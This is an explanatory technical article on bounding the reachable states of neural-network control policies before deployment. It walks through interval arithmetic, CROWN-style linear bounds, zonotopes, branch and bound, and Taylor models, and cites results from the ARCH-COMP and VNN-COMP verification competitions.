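# Bounding the Worst Outcomes an Autonomous Agent Could Reach Before Deployment

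## What does it mean to bound what an agent could reach?

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can enter, given where it may start and what may act on it along the way. It developed in control engineering and computer science, and its test problems come from aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft. To check a learned agent before deployment, an analyst computes a set guaranteed to contain every state into which the agent could drive its environment, then checks whether any state in that set is harmful. If none is, no harmful state can occur as long as the assumptions behind the computation hold.

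### The closed loop and its parts

A first example is adaptive cruise control, one of the twelve test problems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One car follows another, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools must determine whether the follower keeps a safe gap for the next five seconds.

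The **state** is the list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, here the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The **policy** is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here it is a small neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs include the gap and the relative speed, and it outputs a new acceleration command every tenth of a second. The **environment model** is the set of equations that determine how the state changes under that command. Control engineers call the policy the "controller" and the environment the "plant". Together they form a **closed loop**, in which each one's output is the other's input. The analysis has to cover the whole loop because a mild braking command may be harmless or fatal depending on the gap, which depends on all earlier commands.

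The problem has four more parts. The **starting set** contains every state in which the episode may begin. Here, the car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the follower between 10 and 11, with narrow ranges for their speeds. The **horizon** is how long the analyst wants the guarantee to last, here five seconds. The **unsafe set** contains the states that someone has declared harmful. Here, those are the states where the gap is shorter than 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its initial speed. The **disturbance** is an unknown influence that stays within stated limits. The cruise-control problem has none, but another problem in the same competition, which models a simple wheeled vehicle, adds an error of up to 0.0001 in either direction to the commanded acceleration.

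A disturbance in this sense has limits but no assumed probabilities, so a guarantee must hold for the worst sequence of disturbances those limits allow, however unlikely.

In symbols, let x(k) be the state at step k, π the policy, w(k) the disturbance and f the environment model. The closed loop is then

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)),

with x(0) anywhere in the starting set X₀ and each w(k) anywhere in the disturbance set W. The states possible at step k form a set R(k), which follows from the one before it:

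R(0) = X₀, and R(k+1) = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R(k), w in W }.

The **reachable set** for a horizon of N steps is the union of R(0), R(1), ..., R(N), and the loop is safe if that union does not overlap the unsafe set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a similar definition but lets the unsafe set change from step to step and may also require the system to reach a goal set. For continuous-time systems, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) gives the corresponding definition, with differential equations in place of f and a union over every instant of the time interval.

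### An example small enough to solve exactly

Take a state that is a single number x, say the distance of a cart from its mark. At each step the agent applies a correction u and an unknown push w shifts the cart a little further:

x' = x + u + w, with policy u = −0.5x and |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x' is the next state. The cart starts anywhere in [−1, 1].

Substituting the policy gives x' = 0.5x + w. If x lies in the interval [−r, r], then 0.5x lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r], and the push widens that by 0.1 on each side. Every value in the widened interval can in fact occur, since the agent might have been at any point of the old one and the push might take any allowed value. The radius of the exact reachable set therefore obeys

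r' = 0.5r + 0.1.

Starting from 1, the radius goes to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on. Its limit is the radius that the rule leaves unchanged, r = 0.5r + 0.1, which gives r = 0.2. The policy never brings the cart to rest on its mark, because a new push arrives at every step, but in the long run it keeps the error to at most slightly more than 0.2.

The early steps matter as much as the limit. An engineer who looked only at the settled behaviour would find 0.2 and miss that the cart can be at 0.6 after one step. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, counts coverage of both the transient and the steady state among the advantages of reachability computation.

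### Testing and bounding

The obvious alternative, running the loop many times and watching, can miss harm that the loop is able to reach. Suppose harm begins at a distance of 0.29 at step 3. The exact radius at that step is 0.3, so the loop can get there, but only if it starts near the edge of the interval and then gets three pushes in the same direction, all close to full strength. If the start and the pushes are drawn uniformly at random, about one run in 300,000 reaches that distance, so ten thousand simulations would probably show no harm even though the system is unsafe.

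Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covered a negligible fraction of the cases and could miss whole classes of critical ones. Testing can therefore reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A control problem is even harder to test than the multiplier because its states are real numbers, so there is no finite list of cases to try.

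Testing is still useful. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods that search for a disturbance that makes the system fail, which engineers call falsification. Because these methods treat the system as a black box, they can be used on systems too complex for formal proof. In the cart example, a sensible search would always push in the same direction and find the violation at once. But if a search finds no failure, we still don't know whether one is possible.

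Ruling out a violation requires accounting for every reachable state, but computing the reachable set R(k) exactly is rarely possible outside toy examples. Tools therefore compute an **over-approximation**, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also include states that cannot occur. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may still never enter any of them.

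Suppose a tool rounds the cart's disturbance limit up from 0.1 to 0.15. It then computes radii of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875 instead of the exact 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. What the tool can report about step 3 depends on where harm begins.

| Harm begins at | Can the cart get there? | Does the computed set (radius 0.3875) overlap? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | no | no | verified |
| 0.35 | no | yes | unknown |
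| 0.29 | yes | yes | unknown, or falsified once a search finds the run 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |

The three verdicts in general use are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". "Verified" requires an over-approximation that stays clear of the unsafe set, "falsified" requires an actual violating run, and "unknown" covers everything else. Sasaki and colleagues tabulate their results under these verdicts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading tool for bounding neural networks, describes a solver that also uses them.

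A simulator solves differential equations only approximately, so a simulated run that barely touches the unsafe set may do so only because of numerical error. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before it reports "falsified".

A system may be safe even when a tool's verdict is "unknown". In the competition's docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft, for 40 seconds. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew explosively, and it returned "unknown" after 95 seconds of computation. Such a verdict depends partly on the tool. In a stepwise version of the cruise-control problem, Akinwande and colleagues got no conclusive answer from CROWN-Reach, an established tool, but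 their own tool proved safety in half a second.

A method is **sound** if it never reports "safe" when the modelled system can reach the unsafe set. Its **conservativeness** is how far its over-approximation exceeds the true reachable set, here 0.3875 against 0.3. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the set of all conceivable states is a sound over-approximation, but that set can't be used to show that any system is safe. Most of the technical effort in the field goes into finding sets that are tight enough to be useful and still quick to compute.

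The computation can run forward or backward. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that most methods for neural policies work forward. These methods push the starting set through the loop step by step and check whether it meets the unsafe set. Backward methods start with the unsafe set, collect the states from which the loop can enter it within the horizon, and check whether any starting state is among them.

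### What every guarantee is relative to

"Verified" is always short for a longer statement, which names a model, an unsafe set and a horizon.

The model includes the starting set and the limits on disturbances, and small changes to any part of the model can reverse a verdict. In one competition problem, an advisory system tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot has some freedom in how hard to accelerate. For an initial vertical rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the system if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks, it found a violation if the pilot picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each side of the four-dimensional starting set to 40% of the specified length, which left less than 3% of the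 original volume.

How time is represented is also a modelling choice. The TORA problem, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, includes two policies that must bring the cart into a goal region within five seconds. CORA verified both for the continuous equations. Akinwande and colleagues replaced those equations with a simple stepwise approximation, following the competition's rules for discrete-time analysis, and list both specifications as not holding. The two results are compatible because they describe different systems, so anyone who wants to rely on a proof has to ask which of those systems, if either, resembles the real machine.

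A proof covers only the harms that someone included in the unsafe set. The cruise-control specification concerns the gap to the car ahead, so a follower could meet it while braking so hard that a third car runs into it. The proof would not reveal this collision because the model contains no third car.

The time horizon is the simplest of the three limits. A proof that covers the first five seconds does not cover the sixth unless a further argument extends it.

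### From bounded disturbances to neural policies

Set-based reasoning about control dates from around 1970. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed only that the disturbances lay in known bounded sets, and looked for a controller that would succeed under the worst combination of them. Most engineers at the time instead modelled uncertainty as random noise and designed controllers that did well on average. Bertsekas and Rhodes described the problem as a game in which "Nature" picks each disturbance to defeat the controller. They worked backwards from the desired final states to find a "tube" of sets through time within which the controller could always keep the system. They expected the method to be useful in chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry, where a state must stay out of a critical region with certainty.

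A second line of research began in computer science in the early 1980s, when researchers developed model checking. This method automatically proves properties of systems with discrete states, often by computing which states are reachable, and the hardware industry adopted it widely. According to Althoff and colleagues, work on extending these methods to continuous and hybrid systems accelerated in the 1990s. A hybrid system combines continuous change with discrete switching, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off while the room temperature changes gradually. The first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics, Checkmate and d/dt, came out in the early 2000s.

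Neural policies are the most recent stage. ARCH-COMP has had a category for them since 2019, when the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* presented the first results, and the 2026 edition was the eighth. In 1971, Bertsekas and Rhodes could choose the control law themselves, and did so to make the sets fit inside the target. An analyst of a neural policy, by contrast, usually receives a network already trained, by reinforcement learning or by imitation of another controller, and has to bound whatever function the training produced.

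## How can the output of a neural policy be bounded?

In the cruise-control problem, the follower's next position depends on the acceleration its network outputs. To bound the position, an analyst first has to find which accelerations the network could output for all the gaps and speeds possible at that moment. This analysis covers one pass through the network. It starts with a box, meaning a range for each input number, and produces a lower and an upper limit on the output.

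Most such networks alternate between an **affine layer**, which computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, z = Wx + c, and a nonlinear activation function applied to each result. The most common activation function is the **ReLU**, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the sign of every ReLU's input were fixed, the network would reduce to a single affine function, whose limits over a box are easy to compute. But the signs change across the box, and a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete*, so tools start with a method that needs less computation.

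### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network by an interval and applies three rules:

- [a₁, b₁] + [a₂, b₂] = [a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂]
- w·[a, b] = [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, and [wb, wa] if w < 0
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

In an affine layer, the lower limit uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. If z = 2x − 3y + 1, with x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1], the lower limit is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and the upper limit is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A ReLU then turns [−2, 6] into [0, 6]. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

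Each rule is sound, and for this one neuron the answer is exact. Trouble starts when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same input. Take a network with two hidden neurons and the output

u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

This is the absolute value of x, so the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each term and [0, 2] for the sum. No input produces 2, because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as if they varied independently, although both depend on x. This **dependency problem** affects nearly every trained network, since the neurons in a layer usually receive the same inputs.

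The error carries over into later layers. Suppose the network applies another ReLU to output v = ReLU(u − 0.5). The true range of v is [0, 0.5], but intervals give [0, 1.5].

Splitting the input range at 0 gives exact bounds for the small example. For x in [0, 1], the term ReLU(−x) is always zero, so the sum lies in [0, 1]. The same holds for x in [−1, 0] with the terms exchanged. This takes two simple calculations instead of one, but with many inputs the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable.

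### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these cancels x and leaves u ≤ 1. Neither term can be negative, so the range is exactly [0, 1], without any splitting.

The general technique is **linear relaxation**, which replaces a nonlinear function by a linear upper and a linear lower bound on a given region. For a ReLU whose input z lies in [a, b], there are three cases. If b ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If a ≥ 0, the output is always z. If a < 0 < b, the neuron is **unstable**, and

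αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α between 0 and 1.

Only unstable neurons reduce precision, by an amount that depends on how wide [a, b] is. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ab/(b − a). This gap is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 0.25 for [−0.5, 0.5].

Huan Zhang and colleagues built a general method on this idea, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It works backwards from the output. For the three-neuron network above, with z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 as the input of the last ReLU, the steps are:

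1. Bound the output by a line in z. Since z lies in [−0.5, 0.5], v ≤ (z + 0.5)/2.
2. Substitute the affine layer that produces z. This gives v ≤ (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))/2.
3. Replace each ReLU by a line. Where its coefficient is positive, an upper bound on v needs the upper line; where it is negative, the lower line. Here both are positive, so v ≤ ((x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2)/2 = 0.5.
4. Once only the network's inputs remain, take the largest value over the box. A linear function reaches it at a corner, which the signs of the coefficients identify.

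The result, 0.5, is exact. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer.

Step 1 used limits on z, which must themselves be computed. Li and colleagues describe the tightest of the simple methods, which is to treat each hidden neuron as the output and run the same procedure on the part of the network before it. The quality of these limits affects the final bound. With the interval limits [−0.5, 1.5] for z, step 1 would draw a steeper line and the final bound would be 0.75. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation in training, and runs well on the same graphics processors (GPUs).

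The procedure works for any operation that lies between two lines. The 2018 CROWN paper also covers the smooth activation functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Transformers multiply computed quantities together, and Li and colleagues bound these products with a standard inequality. If x ≥ a₁ and y ≥ a₂, then (x − a₁)(y − a₂) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ a₂x + a₁y − a₁a₂.

Some policies score each of a few possible actions and take the one with the best score. To show that such a policy never scores one action better than another, an analyst needs the sign of the difference between the two scores. Bounding the scores separately would bring back the dependency problem. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the property as part of the network's last layer, so the tool bounds the difference itself.

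### Choosing the slopes

The lower line αz has a free slope, and a bad choice can be worse than using intervals. In the absolute-value example, let the slopes be α₁ and α₂. Then

u ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x,

whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −|α₁ − α₂|. With slopes 1 and 0, the bound is −1, while intervals gave 0. Any two equal slopes give the exact answer.

Nobody can find the right slopes for a real network by inspection, so Xu and colleagues use a method called **α-CROWN**, which adjusts every slope α by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Any choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

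The older alternative is a linear program that requires each unstable ReLU's output to satisfy both lower bounds, 0 and z, and the upper line. A solver finds the smallest network output that these constraints allow. Researchers call this the triangle relaxation, after the shape that the three lines enclose. If the limits on the hidden neurons stay fixed, α-CROWN's best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also tighten those limits during its search, which can give a better bound. Linear-program solvers are also hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

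### Zonotopes

CROWN computes bounds on chosen quantities. Other tools pass a whole set through the network, layer by layer. An **abstract domain** is a family of shapes for representing these sets, together with a sound rule for each operation. Boxes with the rules of interval arithmetic are one example.

A **zonotope** is a more flexible shape. It consists of all points of the form

centre + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + ...,

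where the g's are fixed directions and each ε takes any value in [−1, 1]. An affine layer maps a zonotope to another one exactly, because it only transforms the centre and the directions. For an unstable ReLU, the tool encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new ε to cover the band's width.

In the absolute-value example, x = ε₁. The band for an input z in [−1, 1] is z/2 + 1/4 + ε/4, so the two hidden neurons become

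ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4 and −ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/4.

Their sum is 1/2 + ε₂/4 + ε₃/4, which ranges over [0, 1], because the shared ε₁ cancels just as x did before. But the first neuron alone now has the range [−0.5, 1], which is looser than its interval bound of [0, 1]. A tool can keep both descriptions and use whichever is tighter.

Zonotopes suit policies with several outputs. If a policy commands both steering and braking, the shared ε's capture which combinations can occur, while a box would allow every combination. The drawback is that the list of directions grows with every unstable neuron. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe CORA and PyRAT, which propagate zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which also allow linear constraints on the ε's.

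### Branch and bound

All the methods so far can end in "unknown" because their bounds are too loose. A **complete** method always reaches a definite yes or no if it has enough time. The usual way to get completeness from cheap bounds is **branch and bound**, a loop that splits only where the bounds fail. If the property is that the output stays above 0, the steps are:

1. Put the whole problem on a list of open cases.
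2. Compute a lower bound for each of a batch of open cases.
3. Remove every case whose bound is above 0.
4. Search the remaining cases for an input that violates the property. If one turns up, stop and report "falsified".
5. Split each remaining case in two and return to step 2.

The result is "verified" if the list of remaining cases becomes empty, and "unknown" if time runs out first. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, first searches for a violation, then tries a single bounding pass, and splits the problem into cases only if neither step gives an answer. It can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

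**Input splitting**, one of two kinds of splitting, cuts the box along one input. A simple rule is to cut the longest side. A better rule uses the linear bound p·x + q from the last pass and cuts the input with the largest |pᵢ| times width, since that input moves the bound most. Input splitting works well for policies with only a few inputs. Halving every side of the box gives 32 pieces for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs.

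**Neuron splitting** picks an unstable ReLU and creates two cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case. After enough splits no unstable neurons remain, so the loop must end for ReLU networks, though possibly after exponentially many cases. The guarantee does not carry over in this form to smooth functions such as tanh, because splitting never makes them exactly linear.

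Plain CROWN cannot use the conditions that neuron splits add, a drawback that took some years to overcome. A condition such as "this neuron's input is at least 0" cuts off part of the input box, often at an angle. Suppose two inputs x and y lie in [−1, 1], an earlier split requires x − y ≥ 0, and we want the minimum of 2x − y. Over the whole box the minimum is −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, but that point violates the condition. Over the part that satisfies it, the minimum is −1.

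Wang and colleagues bring the condition in with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever x − y ≥ 0, subtracting β(x − y) can only lower the value, so

2x − y ≥ 2x − y − β(x − y) = (2 − β)x + (β − 1)y.

The right-hand side is linear, and we can minimise it over the full box. The bound is −3 at β = 0, −2 at β = 0.5, and −1, the exact answer, at β = 1. As with the slopes, every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent finds good values. This method, **β-CROWN**, optimises the α's and β's together.

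The multipliers also help rule out impossible cases, such as a series of splits that requires both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with plain linear bounds can miss such contradictions and leave an empty case open even after splitting every neuron. They used a linear-program solver to check for them. Applying the same multiplier β to both conditions adds 0.5β to the bound, so a large enough β raises the bound above 0 and closes the case.

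### Exact encodings

One can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. A **mixed-integer linear program** (MILP) describes each unstable ReLU h = ReLU(z), with z in [a, b], by a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ bd, h ≤ z − a(1 − d).

These constraints force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The encoding is exact, so the solver's minimum is the true minimum. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the triangle relaxation. MILP solvers solve this relaxed problem first and then fix one switch after another, so they also carry out a form of branch and bound.

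**Satisfiability modulo theories** (SMT) solvers accept logical formulas that contain arithmetic. The analyst writes each ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0" and asks whether any input in the box violates the property. If the solver proves that none does, the property holds. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, adapts clause learning from these solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

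Exact verification is still a hard problem. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns random 3-SAT logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a certain output is reachable only if the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier for ReLU networks can therefore also solve 3-SAT. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of MILP and SMT methods largely to their limited use of GPUs, and Akinwande and colleagues also find MILP encodings unsuited to large networks. MILP remains useful on small networks, where α,β-CROWN sometimes calls a MILP solver after computing tight limits for the hidden neurons.

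The table compares the methods, with their results on the absolute-value example.

| Method | Range found for u (true range [0, 1]) | Cost | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | about two runs of the network | no |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | grows with the number of unstable neurons | no |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], depending on the slopes | one backward pass per bounded quantity | no |
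| α-CROWN | [0, 1] | many such passes | no |
| Linear program | [0, 1] | one solver call per bound, hard to parallelise | no |
| MILP or SMT | [0, 1] | exponential in the worst case | yes, for ReLU networks |
| Branch and bound with α and β | [0, 1] | exponential in the worst case, but parallel | yes, for ReLU networks |

The example flatters the incomplete methods. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, none of them would normally be exact.

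### What verifiers achieve on networks alone

VNN-COMP has compared these tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In the 2026 edition, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of them (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

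Most of the properties concern robustness, meaning that a classifier keeps its label when the input changes slightly. Others concern aircraft advisories, power grids, database systems and the stability of controllers. This selection from the results of Ladner and colleagues shows how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | limits on the turn advisories | 186 of 186 |
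| Quadrotor controller | 275 | a stability condition | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for altered versions of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | same label when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same label under small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label under small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
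| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | same label under small pixel changes | 36 of 45, no proofs |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network was fully solved, partly because some of its instances let only one pixel vary, while the winning tool failed on more than a third of cases for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The quadrotor network is the smallest in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties.

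Two weaker entries give a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It produced 544 proofs in the main track, compared with the winner's 1,982. Of the 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54. Agate, an early prototype that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85, and the three best tools proved all 139. The comparison isn't clean, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but it fits the theory that even crude bounds can prove many properties when there are few inputs and the tool can split. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, each took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles many of them in about two seconds.

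The people who propose the benchmarks choose the instances, so the 94% does not estimate how often verification works on an arbitrary network. For CIFAR-100, they removed every instance that plain CROWN could verify. A less selective figure comes from the preparation of another benchmark, whose proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. Each classifier was tested on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, including 14% of the runs on the worst network. The permitted changes were small, at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

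Scores can also include undetected wrong answers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT was penalized for ten answers on other benchmarks. One benchmark tests for false proofs by including hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty there. A bounding method may be sound in theory while its implementation contains bugs or rounding errors.

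In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 solved instances, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in 2026, so that year's higher count does not measure progress. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds, computed on a GPU, with branch and bound.

These tools can easily handle policies like the cruise-control network, which has 100 hidden neurons and a few inputs. The 2026 edition included a benchmark on adaptive cruise control in its secondary track, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances. But a five-second run of the closed loop uses the network 50 times, and any looseness in the bounds at one step widens the input box for the next.

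## How is the bound carried around the loop over time?

Forward reachability repeats one operation for every step up to the horizon. From a set that contains all current states, the tool bounds the actions the policy could choose, pushes states and actions through the environment model, and encloses the result in a new set. Write Φ for one pass around the loop and R̂(k) for the computed set at step k. If R̂(k) contains the true set R(k), then

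R̂(k+1) ⊇ Φ(R̂(k)) ⊇ Φ(R(k)) = R(k+1).

The first inclusion holds because the tool over-approximates each pass, and the second because a larger set has a larger image. So if the bound is sound at one step, it is also sound at every later step. It may not stay tight, because the tool must treat any unreachable states in R̂(k) as reachable, and each pass can enlarge this excess.

### Lost correlation between state and action

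Take the cart from the first section again, with x' = x + u + w, policy u = −0.5x and |w| ≤ 0.1. Suppose an analyst bounds the policy on its own, and does so perfectly. For x in [−r, r], the action lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r]. Adding the intervals for x, u and w gives

r' = r + 0.5r + 0.1 = 1.5r + 0.1.

The computed radius grows from 1 to 1.6, 2.5 and 3.85 in the first three steps and reaches about 69 after ten, when the true radius is about 0.2. The interval sum includes cases where the cart is at the far right and the agent pushes it further right, which this policy never does. This is the dependency problem again, now between policy and environment. A better network verifier would not help, because the bound on u was already exact.

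Splitting the interval tightens the bound but takes more computation. Cutting [−r, r] into m equal pieces, bounding each separately and drawing an interval around all the results changes the rule to r' = (0.5 + 1/m)r + 0.1. With two pieces the radius still grows by 0.1 per step, while with ten it settles at 0.25. But ten pieces for each of the six state variables in the cruise-control problem would make a million pieces per step. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that NNV, a tool that bounds the range of the policy's output separately from the environment, split the states of a six-variable attitude-control problem extensively and ran out of memory after 25 of 30 steps.

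The alternative is to keep the action as a function of the state. Suppose a tool finds linear bounds −0.5x − e ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + e. Substituting them before computing any range gives r' = 0.5r + e + 0.1. Each step now adds the error e once, and later steps halve it along with the rest of the radius. With e = 0.05, the radius settles at 0.3.

### Wrapping

A second error, the **wrapping effect**, appears even without a policy. Suppose the state has two coordinates and the environment rotates it by 45° around the origin at each step. If the starting set is an upright square of half-width 1, the smallest upright square that contains it after one step has half-width √2. The next step rotates that larger square, so the box grows by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide and has 256 times the area.

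Shorter steps make the box grow more over a full turn. Each turn by an angle θ (up to 90°) multiplies the half-width by cos θ + sin θ, so steps of 10° give a box about 200 times too wide after one full turn. As the steps shrink toward zero, this factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

In the turned square, the possible values of one coordinate depend on the other. A zonotope can represent this dependence, unlike an upright box, because a rotation turns the zonotope's directions. But disturbances add directions, as unstable neurons do, so tools periodically merge the small ones into a box, which brings back some wrapping. Nonlinear environments also bend sets into curved shapes that a flat-sided zonotope can't match exactly.

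### Taylor models

A **Taylor model** bounds a quantity with a polynomial plus a remainder interval, p(x₀) + I, where x₀ is the starting state. For each x₀ in the starting set, the quantity lies in p(x₀) + I. Adding two Taylor models therefore preserves their shared dependence on x₀.

To add two Taylor models, the tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. Multiplication produces terms of higher degree, which the tool cuts off at a chosen limit. Writing B(p) for an interval that contains the range of p, the product of p + I and q + J has the remainder

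I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(the terms cut off).

If the degree limit is 2, for example, (x₀ + x₀²)·x₀ becomes x₀² plus the range of x₀³. That range is ±1 for x₀ in [−1, 1] but only ±0.001 for x₀ in [−0.1, 0.1], which is one reason narrow starting sets are much easier to handle.

Most environments run continuously, while the policy acts once per control period. POLAR, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, handles each period as follows:

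1. Compute a Taylor model of the action from the Taylor model of the current state.
2. Hold the action fixed and integrate the differential equations over the period, in short segments. The resulting **flowpipe** for each segment covers every instant in it, so harm between two decisions cannot slip through.
3. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the period and use it as the state for the next one.

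Step 2 needs a guaranteed solution of the equations, which a tool can get by guessing and checking. Suppose the equation is dx/dt = −x over 0.1 seconds, with x₀ in [−1, 1], and the tool guesses that x(t) lies in x₀(1 − t) + I, where I = [−0.006, 0.006]. The true solution satisfies x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds. Substituting the guess into the right-hand side gives x₀(1 − t) + x₀t²/2, with an error of up to 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0006. Since x₀t²/2 is at most 0.005 in size, the total deviation from x₀(1 − t) is at most 0.0056. This is within I, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution's deviation is also within I; it actually reaches about 0.0048. If the check fails, the tool widens I or shortens the time segment.

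In step 1, POLAR replaces each activation function by a polynomial with a remainder, layer by layer. A Taylor expansion requires derivatives, which the ReLU lacks at 0, so POLAR also uses Bernstein polynomials, which only require a continuous function. On [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 for the ReLU is (z + 1)²/4. It exceeds the ReLU by at most 0.25, half the maximum gap for the straight upper line. POLAR computes both kinds where it can and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder for the layer's output. It compares them at the output because a polynomial that fits the activation function more closely can still lead to a larger remainder there. In a sigmoid example from Huang and colleagues, the more accurate polynomial led to a remainder almost twice as wide.

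The polynomial keeps the correlation that comes from the starting state, but the remainder is the weak point because it loses all other correlation. In the cart example, the first push goes into the remainder, so x₁ = 0.5x₀ + I, where I has radius 0.1. At the next step the polynomial parts combine correctly, but the remainders of x₁ and u are plain intervals, so their radii add. The remainder's radius therefore grows by the earlier rule, i' = 1.5i + 0.1, and passes 11 after ten steps.

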